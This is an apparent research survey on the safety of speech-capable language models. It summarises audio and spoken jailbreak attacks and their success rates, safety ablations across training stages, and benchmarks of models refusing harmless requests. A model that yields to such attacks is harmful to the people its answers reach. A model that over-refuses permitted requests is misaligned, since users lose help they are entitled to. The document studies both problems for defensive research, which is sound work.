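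A model this confused can appear safe. Leaving out the three models below 10% raises the correlation under attack from 0.17 to 0.50 but barely changes the correlation without an attack, which becomes 0.75. With nine models, a correlation would need to be about 0.70 to be significant at the same 5% level, so this result only weakly suggests that the more capable of the remaining models resist attacks better. When the attacker could try many persuasive wordings, SpeechGPT gave a harmful answer to at least one attack variant on 93.1% of questions. It therefore understands at least some speech, and some of its failure on exams must come from not answering in the required form.

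Changing the language is a more direct check, because the model and the meaning of the questions stay the same. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 58.9% of the questions in English and 6.1% in Korean. VITA-1.0's rate was 41.5% in English and 1.2% in Spanish. Peng and colleagues suspect that these models had too little training data in other languages, which would lower the rates without making the models more careful. Qwen2-Audio's rate rose instead, from 7.3% in English to 25.2% in Korean and 27.2% in Portuguese. Perhaps it understands those languages well enough to answer but learned to refuse mainly in English.

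Aloufi and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the requests that a model understood. They put 1,400 harmful requests, 100 in each of 14 categories, to Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal in a single synthetic voice. Averaged over the categories, Qwen2-Audio refused 46.2% of the requests it understood and gave risky or harmful answers to 11.4%, compared with 50.0% and 9.9% for Phi-4-multimodal. Qwen2-Audio's good record in English therefore doesn't come from mishearing. The 1.5-point gap in risky or harmful answers is small enough to be chance, and two models can't establish a trend.

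Phi-4-multimodal gave harmful answers slightly less often than Qwen2-Audio, but its harmful answers scored three times as high for toxic language, at 8.4 against 2.7. Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers ranged from 4.6% on controversial topics to 21.4% on drug abuse, so a benchmark with a different mix of topics could easily reverse the ranking.

### Capability helps against some attacks and not others

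The average over eight attacks hides large differences between them. Under one attack, which makes a limited number of simple edits to the sound, accuracy and resistance are strongly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.80. GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to 5.7% of the questions, Gemini to 9.3%, and LLaMA-Omni to 97.6%. A related attack tries hundreds of edited copies and succeeds if any of them works. Under this attack, the correlation falls to 0.34, Gemini's rate rises to 97.6%, and only GPT-4o-Audio stays below 80%, at 65.4%.

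For two of the written attacks read aloud, which both place the request inside a longer scenario, the correlation is negative (−0.43 and −0.46), meaning that more accurate models were more vulnerable. One of these attacks worked on 72.4% of the questions with Gemini and 62.6% with GLM-4-Voice, but on no more than 12.6% with SpeechGPT, Spirit LM or SALMONN. The same attack in writing had succeeded on 49% to 83% of the questions with those three weak models, so they were hardly resisting it. They probably couldn't follow the scenario when they heard it. A model that understands speech well is more likely to recognise a harmful request through slight distortion, but also more likely to follow an elaborate spoken attack to the end.

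Capability made little practical difference against the most successful attack. The attack's success rate averaged 96.2% over the twelve models, with 91.1% for GPT-4o-Audio and 95.1% for Gemini. SpeechGPT had the lowest rate, 83.3%. In the version of the attack behind these figures, another language model rewords the request and a synthetic voice speaks the result, so the 96.2% is mostly evidence about wording. Peng and colleagues nevertheless group the attack with those designed for audio and treat it as evidence that models fail when someone manipulates the signal. As in *SpeechGuard*, false alarms may also inflate the average somewhat, because GPT-4o both guided the rewording and judged the answers.

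A white-box version of the attack, tested on three of the models, is closer to the experiment in *SpeechGuard*. The last column uses the same denominator as Peri and colleagues and assumes that questions that had already failed still failed.

| Model | JSR, no attack (%) | JSR, white-box attack (%) | Share of initially safe answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 82.9 | 82 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9 | 88.2 | 71 |
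| SpeechGPT | 20.7 | 72.4 | 65 |

Qwen2-Audio's safety advantage over LLaMA-Omni falls from 52 points to 5 under attack. By total count, LLaMA-Omni is the least safe of the three models under attack, but Qwen2-Audio, the most accurate, loses the largest share of its original safety. As in *SpeechGuard*, good behaviour on ordinary harmful questions gave little protection against an attacker with full access.

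However, access to the weights mattered less here than in *SpeechGuard*. The attacker without access succeeded more often on all three models, at rates from 83.3% to 100%, because that attacker could change the words.

Some tests with altered audio measure properties of a model's answers other than safety. Chen and colleagues added echo, noise and clipping, and scored how helpful the answers to harmless questions remained. They found that a model's robustness depended largely on its speech encoder, and that VITA, whose encoder had less training, was the least robust. Aloufi and colleagues computed perturbations on a separate speech recogniser and tested them on Qwen2-Audio. Their main results cover the speed, length, tone and meaning of the answers. The meaning stayed close to that of the original answers, with an average similarity of about 0.84 on a scale where 1 is identical. Qwen2-Audio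 evidently still understood most of the questions, but a model that understands a harmful question may either refuse or answer it.

### Models that match on one measure and differ on another

A developer comparing GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini on the usual scores would have seen little difference. They were within two points of each other on OpenBookQA, and without an attack they gave harmful answers to 8 and 14 of the 246 questions, respectively. Across the eight attacks, however, Gemini's average rate of harmful answers was 30 points higher. The gap was widest on the attack in which a scenario was read aloud, where the rate was 5.7% for GPT-4o-Audio and 72.4% for Gemini.

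DiVA and LLaMA-Omni use the same speech encoder and closely related 8-billion-parameter backbones from the Llama 3 family. In VoiceBench, both did about as well as guessing on multiple-choice questions, and their overall task scores differ by six points. DiVA refused 98.3% of harmful spoken requests and LLaMA-Omni refused 11.4%, although LLaMA-Omni refused 98.5% of the same requests when they were written. So a model can refuse very reliably without being especially capable, and a speech model may refuse poorly even if its backbone refuses well.

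Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5 are the most useful pair for examining a trade-off between task performance and safety, because they are the only two open models in the set with the same listed backbone, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. VITA-1.5 is 40 points more accurate on OpenBookQA, but the two models differ little in safety, with or without an attack. Without an attack, Freeze-Omni gave 32 harmful answers and VITA-1.5 gave 36, a difference well within chance. Their average rates under attack were 65.4% and 62.9%, respectively.

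### Why the correlation can't settle the causal question

Even the solid correlation of 0.78 is weak evidence about how a given model's safety changes when its developer trains it to be more helpful. The ten open models have nine different backbones and vary in size. VITA-1.0 has 87 billion parameters, about ten times as many as most of the others, yet only LLaMA-Omni was less safe without an attack. Its successor, VITA-1.5, is far smaller, more accurate and safer, but the developers changed the backbone as well as the training, so the gains can't be attributed to training alone. The size of the two commercial models and the amount of safety training they received are unknown.

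A positive correlation can even coexist with a real trade-off. Suppose that each unit of a developer's general effort adds 10 points of helpfulness and 8 points of safety, and that every point of helpfulness costs 0.3 points of safety. The net change in safety for each unit of effort is

8 − (0.3 × 10) = 5

Across developers, the more helpful models would be safer, even though any developer who made their model more helpful without the accompanying safety work would make it less safe. The numbers are invented, but neither benchmark rules out this pattern.

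Another plausible explanation is that helpfulness has no effect on safety, and both depend on how well a speech model preserves its backbone's abilities. The VoiceBench cascade of Whisper and Llama-3.1-8B has the same speech encoder and backbone as LLaMA-Omni, but it scores 73.7 on spoken tasks and refuses 98.1% of harmful requests, while LLaMA-Omni scores 42.9 and refuses 11.4%. LLaMA-Omni therefore loses much of the backbone's ability to answer and refuse when it produces spoken answers. If speech models differ mainly in how much of this ability they keep, the better ones will be both more helpful and safer on ordinary questions.

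The age of the models also limits these rankings. The GPT-4o-Audio version that Peng and colleagues tested dates from December 2024, and several of the open models are older. Newer models with high task scores could resist attacks better or have the same weaknesses, and these rankings give no basis for predicting which.

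## How the training data and training stages move helpfulness and safety

Ablations compare the same model trained with and without one ingredient, so they can show whether that ingredient reduces safety. Peri and colleagues ran several in 2024 while building the *SpeechGuard* models. For each, they report the model's helpfulness and its safety on ordinary harmful questions. The models are small by today's standards, with backbones from 2022 and 2023. In most comparisons, the ingredient that made a model more helpful also made it safer or left its safety about the same. The clear exception was a backbone that had already had safety training.

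### Learning to transcribe before learning to answer

In the first stage of the two-stage recipe, the team pre-trained the convolution layers between the encoder and the backbone, and the weights that combine the encoder's layers, on speech recognition. In the second stage, they trained the same parts further on spoken questions and added LoRA matrices to the backbone. In the one-stage recipe, they trained all of these parts on spoken questions from the start.

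With the Mistral backbone, the extra stage raised helpfulness from 55% to 79% and plain safety from 63.1% to 81.4%. With Flan-T5, helpfulness rose from 26% to 42%. Plain safety was already near its maximum and fell slightly, from 98.3% to 97.5%, a difference of three recordings out of 360.

The published percentages are enough to work out what kinds of answer the Mistral models gave to the 360 harmful recordings.

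| Answer to a harmful recording | Without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and relevant | 219 | 292 |
| Safe but irrelevant | 8 | 1 |
| Unsafe and relevant | 101 | 64 |
| Unsafe but irrelevant | 32 | 3 |

Pre-training made plain safety better by 66 recordings, 29 of which came from removing nearly all the answers that were both irrelevant and unsafe. Without pre-training, 32 of the 40 irrelevant answers were unsafe. In one example from the paper, a question about making a firearm at home got a list that began with gathering a firearm, ammunition and a target, which answers a different question but still counts as unsafe. Better hearing could have lowered plain safety if most of the irrelevant answers had been harmless, as they often are when a model mishears a harmful question.

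The other 37 come from a fall in unsafe answers that were on topic. Peri and colleagues attribute the gains from pre-training to better speech recognition. That could also explain the fall here, since a model may recognize the subject of a question but miss the words that make it harmful. The amount of training speech may also matter. Without pre-training, the model had to learn to recognize speech, answer and refuse from 150 hours of synthetic speech. Pre-training added 2,500 hours of speech with varied speakers, accents and background noise. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

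A later study, *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025), shows the same pattern within single training runs. It tested speech models at intervals during training, using some of the same test sets as VoiceBench. One run trained all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 backbone. Between 2,000 and 10,000 steps, the model's score on spoken harmful requests rose from 77.5% to 98.5%, and its accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 25%, which is no better than guessing, to 49%. Its score on written harmful requests rose only from 96.7% to 99.0%. In a LoRA run, the score on spoken harmful requests rose from 32% to 80% between 2,000 and 6,000 steps, while the score on written ones was 88% at both points. These models could already refuse written requests, and they mostly learned to do the same for spoken ones. However, the first model's score for following spoken instructions about the form of an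 answer fell slightly, from 15.6% to 13.4%.

Some newer and much stronger models are still trained on transcription first. In *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion*, Chen, Ku and colleagues (2026) first trained their model to transcribe, with the backbone frozen, and then trained it on 600,000 spoken instructions mixed with some transcription examples. The finished model scored 86.9 overall on VoiceBench with its reasoning mode on. That score is weak evidence about safety, because only one of the nine test sets behind it measures refusal.

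Training on more transcription can have drawbacks. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *AzeroS* that speech models trained on many tasks at once often drift towards transcription-style answers, probably because speech recognition dominates their training data. They also argue that a model trained to transcribe learns to keep the sounds that identify words and to discard emotion and the speaker's identity. That loss would matter for safety whenever the tone of a request reveals its intent, but the wording of the *SpeechGuard* questions is enough to show that they are harmful.

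### What the backbone contributes

With both training stages and the full data mix, the Flan-T5 model was safer than the Mistral model on ordinary questions but much less helpful. The same contrast appeared without speech training, when the team fine-tuned the two backbones on the written form of the data. Flan-T5 scored 53% for helpfulness and 97.8% for safety, while Mistral scored 88% and 63.9%. Both backbones had answered almost every harmful question before this fine-tuning, but Flan-T5 learned to refuse more completely from the examples than Mistral did. The paper doesn't establish why.

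Mistral was also 17.5 points safer as a speech model than after fine-tuning on text. Mishearing can't explain this, because only one of the speech model's safe answers was irrelevant. This fits the follow-up by Alexos and colleagues, who describe their speech models as about as safe as their text-only counterparts, or safer, when nobody attacks them.

Backbones differ partly because their developers gave them different amounts of safety training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of text models, compared checkpoints from successive training stages. The models refused almost nothing before instruction tuning. Afterwards, they reliably refused harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. A speech model built on a well-aligned backbone may therefore inherit some over-refusal along with the safety.

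### Forgetting, and why harmless questions go into the mix

Training a speech model for safety using only harmful questions and refusals can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) traces the idea to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Each training step changes the weights to reduce errors on the current examples, and nothing in that calculation preserves the model's answers to other questions. Freezing the backbone's original weights doesn't prevent forgetting if LoRA matrices are trained alongside them, because those matrices change the backbone's output.

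Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, measured how bad this can get. They trained a Llama backbone to transcribe speech, then to produce speech, and finally to answer spoken questions. They repeated the sequence with experience replay, which mixes examples from earlier training into each new stage. The table shows accuracy in percent. They ran the written tests before and after all the speech training.

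| Test | Original backbone | Speech training without replay | Speech training with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written general questions (LLaMA-Questions) | 70.0 | 14.3 | 66.3 |
| Written trivia | 78.9 | 6.0 | 66.4 |
| Following written instructions (strict score) | 67.1 | 9.2 | 47.5 |
| Spoken general questions, answered in text | – | 7.3 | 50.3 |

Without replay, the model forgot so much that it could hardly answer spoken questions, the task it was being trained for. It forgot the most in the stage where it learned to produce speech. Two remedies that need fewer resources, averaging the weights from different stages and scaling down the LoRA matrices, left accuracy on the written general questions at or below 19.3%.

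Replay needed surprisingly little data. At each stage, Hsiao and colleagues drew a sample from every earlier dataset equal to 0.5% of the size of the new one:

new training set = current data + samples from each earlier dataset

The transcription data contains about 280,000 recordings, so roughly 1,400 written questions and answers were enough for that stage. The forgetting was probably worse than it would be in *SpeechGuard*, because this model also had to learn 10,000 new speech tokens and the team retrained several of its layers in full. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) also found substantial forgetting of text abilities in several speech-adapted models.

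*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why replay works. Let p_old(x) be the probability that the model gave to a text x before the new training, and p_new(x) the probability it gives afterwards. The distance between the old and new behaviour (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

average, over texts x drawn from the old model, of [ log p_old(x) − log p_new(x) ]

The new training can't change the first term, so reducing the distance means raising p_new(x) on texts the old model would have produced. Ordinary training on those texts raises p_new(x). In a test with a very small model that learned four number tasks in sequence, replaying the model's own generated text eliminated forgetting.

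The formula also suggests that replay protects only the behaviour its examples cover. Replaying harmless questions with useful answers should preserve a backbone's ability to answer, but these examples contain no refusals. Hsiao and colleagues didn't measure safety, so their results can't show whether the backbone still refuses harmful requests.

### Adding general instruction data

Peri and colleagues expected that training on safety data alone would cause catastrophic forgetting and damage helpfulness in particular, so they added spoken versions of Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. They call this experience replay, although Alpaca is at best a stand-in for the backbones' original training data. To measure its effect, they retrained three of their models without Alpaca. All six models had speech-recognition pre-training and spoken refusal data, and all figures are percentages.

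| Backbone | General instruction data | Helpfulness | Plain safety | Relevance | Safe and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | No | 24 | 92.2 | 99.2 | 91.9 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | 42 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 97.5 |
| Mistral | No | 68 | 72.5 | 98.3 | 71.9 |
| Mistral | Yes | 79 | 81.4 | 98.9 | 81.1 |
| Mistral, safety-tuned | No | 54 | 91.9 | 99.7 | 91.9 |
| Mistral, safety-tuned | Yes | 81 | 84.2 | 99.2 | 83.9 |

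For the first two backbones, adding harmless questions raised both helpfulness and plain safety. For the safety-tuned Mistral, it raised helpfulness by 27 points but lowered plain safety by almost 8 points, or 28 recordings. Peri and colleagues again see a "healthy tension" in this pair of rows. They conclude that general instruction data is worth including and that safety still has room to improve. They link the drop in safety, where the other backbones had gained, to whether the backbone had safety training, but they don't propose a mechanism.

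All three changes in plain safety are probably real, because each is at least about two standard errors even if the two recordings of each question count as one. The 11-point gain in helpfulness for the ordinary Mistral is less certain, because it was measured on 100 questions. The table also gives only one result per model, and a second training run on the same data could differ by a few points.

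### The frontier, and why the direction reverses

Picture the six models on a chart with helpfulness increasing to the right and plain safety increasing upwards. A model is on the frontier if no other model beats it on one measure without losing on the other. Three of the six qualify:

- Flan-T5 with general data, at 42 and 97.5
- safety-tuned Mistral without general data, at 54 and 91.9
- safety-tuned Mistral with general data, at 81 and 84.2

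The other three models lie inside the frontier, each below and to the left of at least one model on it. Adding general data moved Flan-T5 and the ordinary Mistral up and to the right. The safety-tuned Mistral started on the frontier and moved along it, losing about 0.3 points of plain safety for each point of helpfulness gained.

The frontier describes these six models, and better data could push it outwards, which is presumably what Peri and colleagues mean by room for improvement. The frontier still helps explain why comparisons across developers may show no trade-off. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 text models and found a correlation of only −0.03 between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. A few of the models form a frontier, and each of the rest does worse than some frontier model on at least one measure and no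 better on the other. Airavata, one of the models off the frontier, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

A model inside the frontier can improve in both helpfulness and safety, but that doesn't explain why training on harmless questions should improve refusals. Better speech recognition may be part of the reason, since Alpaca adds many hours of spoken training, but the relevance scores suggest that its effect isn't large. For the ordinary Mistral, general data raised the number of relevant answers only from 354 to 356, while the number of unsafe but relevant answers fell from 95 to 64. Pre-training, by contrast, eliminated many irrelevant answers. General data could still have reduced smaller recognition errors, and the greater amount of training overall could also have helped, because the ablation removes data without replacing it.

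Without general data, the models built on the two Mistral backbones scored far apart. The ordinary one scored 68 for helpfulness and 72.5 for plain safety, and the safety-tuned one scored 54 and 91.9. With general data, they scored almost the same, at 79 and 81.4 for the ordinary one and 81 and 84.2 for the safety-tuned one. The final mix of spoken questions seems to have largely determined how readily the models refused, whatever the backbone had learned before. That would explain why plain safety rose in one model and fell in the other, since they approached a similar balance from opposite sides. This is an inference from four models, and the mix doesn't set the balance alone, because Flan-T5 ended up with a quite different one.

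The drop in the safety-tuned model is easier to explain. Its backbone was already tuned to refuse, so adding refusal data probably made it refuse many harmless questions. Adding useful answers then probably corrected this but also removed some correct refusals. Text models show the same tradeoff. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested safety training with and without 100 harmless examples. Without them, attacks succeeded on 1.3% to 2.0% of harmful requests, but the models refused up to 54.7% of harmless ones. Including the examples substantially reduced over-refusal but raised the attack success rate to between 4.0% and 7.3%. Peri and colleagues report no over-refusal rate, and the relevance score covers only harmful questions, so the explanation is unconfirmed for their models.

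A rough calculation suggests that fewer refusals are only part of the 27-point gain in helpfulness. Suppose the model gives each question a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. If the scores of harmful questions follow a bell curve, a fall in refusals from 91.9% to 84.2% means that the threshold rose by 0.4 standard deviations. If the scores of harmless questions follow a bell curve of the same width, that shift can change the share refused by at most

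2 × Φ(0.2) − 1 = 0.16

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. So at most 16 of the 27 points would come from a greater willingness to answer, and the rest would have to come from better answers, as one would expect if general data also prevents forgetting. With 100 test questions, however, the true gain in helpfulness could be anywhere from about 15 to 39 points, so a change of threshold alone is just about possible.

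*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that finished models became less safe when fine-tuned on harmless audio. The experiments above combined harmless data with refusals, so they don't show that harmless data is safe to add at every stage of training.

### The missing attacks

Peri and colleagues didn't report attacks on any of the three models trained without general instruction data. The safety-tuned Mistral results therefore show a trade-off between helpfulness and safety in the absence of an attack, but not whether general data makes a model more vulnerable to attack. This is the largest gap in the ablations, because the safety-tuned Mistral trained with general data lost 97% of its safe and relevant answers under attack.

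The safety-tuned model gave safe and relevant answers to 331 of the 360 harmful recordings when trained without general data and 302 when trained with it, a difference of 8 percentage points. Only the model trained with general data has a white-box attack result, with 9 of its 302 answers holding. A result for the other model could change the assessment of general data. If the attack had also broken 97% of that model's 331 answers, about 10 would have held, and the safety advantage of leaving out general data would have almost disappeared. If the attack had broken only 80%, about 66 would have held, which would suggest that general data greatly reduces robustness.

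The first outcome seems more likely. Flan-T5 trained with general data was safer on ordinary questions than any version of Mistral, and it lost 95.2% of its safe and relevant answers under the same attack. But Flan-T5 is a different backbone, and a model that refuses harmful and harmless questions alike might need a larger input change before it complies. Flan-T5's pre-training is the only ablation with attack results both with and without the ablated step, and the two success rates were within two points of each other. Alexos and colleagues later attacked models trained with different amounts of harmless data, but only as part of adversarial training, where the best amount depended on the size of the backbone.

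## Training models to refuse, and the cost in refused harmless questions

Refusal training usually makes a model decline some harmless questions as well as harmful ones. Experiments since *SpeechGuard* show that how often this happens depends heavily on which harmless questions developers include in the training, and that some models are much better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alike.

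### How refusals spread to harmless requests

The clearest evidence on why refusal training makes models refuse harmless questions comes from text models. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, point out that much of the wording of a harmful request is harmless. A request for help with a fake testimonial video includes the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and refusal training pairs the whole request with a refusal. Nothing in the training example indicates which words justify the refusal, so the model can also learn to associate refusing with the harmless phrases, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

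To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request, removing the harmful part and keeping the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They also made three paraphrases of each rewritten request, each less similar to the original than the last. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that refused very little to begin with, minimising

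α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless requests)

where α sets the weight on refusals. The table shows the percentage of these harmless requests that the model refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | Mostly weighted to harmless data (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten request | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
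| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Loosest paraphrase | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

Training on refusals alone made the model refuse almost everything in this test. Adding harmless data helped most with harmless requests that least resembled the harmful ones, but the model still refused 71% of the harmless requests that were most similar to harmful ones.

Xue and colleagues therefore tried using the rewritten requests, paired with useful answers, as the harmless training data, but they had only 248 of them. For comparison, they used about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, the same instruction set that Peri and colleagues added to their speech models. Results are given as percentages.

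| Test | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School maths problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The look-alikes are the hard prompts from *OR-Bench*, a benchmark by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025). Compared with Alpaca, the rewritten requests greatly reduced over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe (last row). The model still refused far more general requests and look-alikes than before training.

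A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems has been trained unusually strongly to refuse, so these effects may differ in size in other models. When the team trained the same model with reinforcement learning, the Alpaca version refused no maths problems but still refused 98.5% of the look-alikes. Resemblance seems to matter more than the amount of data. When Xue and colleagues replaced the rewritten requests with looser paraphrases, refusals of general user requests rose from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%, about the same as with Alpaca.

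### Pushing harmful and harmless questions apart

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, applied a similar idea to speech. Their method fine-tunes speech models that are already trained, and they tested it on three generations of one family: Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. It works on the backbone's final internal state, the vector from which the model chooses the first token of its answer. Harmful and harmless questions produce separate clusters of these vectors in a well-aligned model, but the vectors were mixed together in Qwen-Audio, the oldest and least safe of the three.

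The method has five steps:

1. **Pair the questions.** The team took 700 harmful questions and had GPT-4-Turbo change one to three words in each to make a harmless twin. A question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them. Synthetic voices read out both versions.
2. **Find the shift towards refusal.** The team recorded the model's internal state for each harmful question while a written instruction told it to refuse. They subtracted the state for the harmless twin, without that instruction, and averaged the differences over all pairs to get a vector Δ.
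3. **Keep the part that produces refusals.** Refusals by these models usually begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry". The score for that token is a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state, so the p-th number in Δ adds wₚΔₚ to it. The team kept the numbers that raise the score most and set the others to zero, because those might only reflect differences in what the questions mean.
4. **Set the targets.** For a harmful question, the target is the model's original state plus the trimmed Δ. For a harmless one, it is the original state minus the trimmed Δ.
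5. **Fine-tune the model.** The team trained LoRA matrices on the backbone, with the audio encoder frozen, to move each state to its target.

The training minimises

sum over questions of ‖state − target‖² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ stands for the model's weights during fine-tuning and θ₀ for its original weights. The last term is a penalty on large changes to the weights, intended to limit both forgetting and over-refusal. Pushing the harmless questions the other way matters because a model could otherwise reach the harmful targets by shifting every question towards refusal. The method needs no written answers to learn from, and a run took about 35 minutes on two A100 GPUs.

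### What the method gains and costs

Yang, Qu and colleagues compared their method with four kinds of supervised fine-tuning, all with the same penalty on weight changes:

- **Complete answers:** the model learned from 1,400 questions with safe answers. Over-refusal fell below 1%, but the models often became less safe. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of harmful answers to audio with text rose from 10% to 34%.
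- **First token, with harmless twins:** the model learned only how to begin its answer, with "I" for harmful questions and its usual opening for harmless ones. Over-refusal was between 6.2% and 10.1%.
- **First token, with unrelated harmless questions:** over-refusal was between 8.0% and 18.1%. The models gave slightly fewer harmful answers than with the twins.
- **Recovery from a bad start:** the model learned to switch to a refusal after beginning a harmful answer. Over-refusal was between 16.7% and 85.5%.

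Using twins instead of unrelated harmless questions reduced over-refusal by 6.2 points on average. This agrees with Xue and colleagues' results on text. It is more direct evidence for speech models because the harmful questions and the training method were the same in both cases.

The team chose first-token training with twins as the main baseline for the new method. The table's three middle columns show what percentage of answers to unaltered harmful questions were harmful. AIR-Bench, a test of spoken conversation, scores helpfulness from 0 to 10. Qwen-Audio can't take audio without text.

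| Model and training | Audio with text | Text only | Audio only | Over-refusal (%) | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio, original | 56.65 | 19.49 | – | 1.14 | 6.03 |
| First token, with twins | 7.60 | 3.77 | – | 7.83 | 5.56 |
| Reshaping | 7.54 | 0.46 | – | 2.51 | 5.43 |
| Reshaping, no penalty | 6.86 | 0.74 | – | 4.46 | 4.66 |
| Qwen2-Audio, original | 28.11 | 10.93 | 6.17 | 1.31 | 6.86 |
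| First token, with twins | 2.63 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 10.11 | 6.83 |
| Reshaping | 5.94 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 2.06 | 6.83 |
| Reshaping, no penalty | 5.43 | 2.63 | 2.57 | 9.14 | 6.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 10.00 | 13.09 | 8.63 | 1.66 | 5.59 |
| First token, with twins | 2.23 | 2.57 | 1.54 | 6.17 | 5.24 |
| Reshaping | 2.06 | 2.69 | 1.66 | 2.17 | 5.53 |
| Reshaping, no penalty | 1.77 | 3.37 | 2.40 | 2.91 | 5.51 |

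Reshaping made all three models much safer in every input mode and raised over-refusal by only 0.88 points on average, compared with 6.67 for the baseline. The percentages are consistent with 350 harmless questions answered five times each, so 0.88 points would be about 15 answers out of 1,750. But Qwen2-Audio gave fewer harmful answers with the baseline than with reshaping.

Without the penalty, Qwen2-Audio's over-refusal rose to 9.14%, while Qwen-Audio lost more than a point of helpfulness. Even with the penalty, Qwen-Audio became less helpful as it became safer, and its AIR-Bench score dropped from 6.03 to 5.43. The two newer models hardly changed. In a separate test that converted all the instructions to speech, Qwen2.5-Omni's harmful answers fell from 8.63% to 1.60%, but its over-refusal rose from 1.49% to 2.17% and its VoiceBench score fell from 73.4 to 72.2.

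Yang, Qu and colleagues summarise each result by subtracting the rise in over-refusal from the fall in harmful answers. This weights a point of each equally, although most users ask far more harmless questions than harmful ones. Suppose Qwen2-Audio gets 10,000 spoken questions, of which 100 are harmful, and its measured rates apply. First-token training would prevent about 5 harmful answers and add about 870 refusals of harmless questions. Reshaping would prevent about 4 and add about 75. Whether either method is worth using depends on how much damage a harmful answer would do, but here reshaping gives most of the benefit with less than a tenth of the added refusals.

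Choosing how much of Δ to keep still means trading harmful answers against over-refusal. For Qwen2-Audio, keeping 12.5% of the numbers in Δ gave 8.40% harmful answers to audio with text and 1.37% over-refusal, while keeping 51% gave 5.71% and 3.89%. The team chose 25% after seeing results on the same benchmark, so the reported balance may be slightly better than it would be on new questions.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

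The original models refused under 2% of the harmless questions in that benchmark. *AOR-Bench*, from a different team (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026), is harder because its requests sound harmful until one hears the background sound. To give an invented example, a question about how to take out the guards at the gate is probably harmless if a video game is playing.

The team built 50 background scenes from farming, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports, and combined each with 10 spoken requests. The resulting 500 recordings are the harmless set, and the same 500 requests without a background are the harmful set. Variations in the speaker's gender, emotion and speed bring the total to 3,000. Several language models voted on whether each request was harmless in context. Three people then checked 50 of the recordings. Their majority votes rated 92.0% of the requests harmful on their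 own and 95.3% harmless with the background, so a perfect score on either set is not a realistic goal.

Yang, Chun and colleagues tested twelve models and calculated three figures for each:

over-refusal rate O = refused harmless recordings / all harmless recordings

true-refusal rate T = refused harmful recordings / all harmful recordings

balance score M = 2T(1 − O) / (T + (1 − O))

The balance score is the harmonic mean of T and 1 − O, so it is high only if a model refuses most harmful requests and few harmless ones. Given M and O, one can solve for the true-refusal rate:

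T = M(1 − O) / (2(1 − O) − M)

Qwen2-Audio has M = 0.828 and O = 0.178, which gives

T = (0.828 × 0.822) / (1.644 − 0.828) = 0.834

The true-refusal rates in the table come from this calculation. Each corresponds to a whole number of recordings out of 500 and gives the published balance score when put back into the formula. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Over-refusal | True refusal | Balance score |
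|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8 | 83.4 | 82.80 |
| MiMo-Audio | 18.0 | 41.2 | 54.84 |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 20.2 | 26.0 | 39.22 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 26.8 | 63.6 | 68.06 |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.0 | 90.4 | 78.90 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 48.2 | 54.16 |
| GPT-Audio | 42.8 | 41.6 | 48.17 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 43.8 | 55.6 | 55.90 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 44.2 | 56.0 | 55.90 |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 45.4 | 56.8 | 55.68 |
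| Qwen3-Omni | 48.8 | 68.8 | 58.71 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 66.2 | 82.6 | 47.97 |

These over-refusal rates come from a deliberately difficult test and indicate little about everyday use. Qwen2-Audio refused 17.8% of these harmless recordings but only 1.3% of the ordinary harmless questions that Yang, Qu and colleagues used.

### Caution and discrimination

Qwen2-Audio and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite refused about the same share of harmful requests, yet Gemini refused nearly four times as many harmless ones. A difference in general caution can't explain this gap, because a more cautious model should refuse more requests of both kinds.

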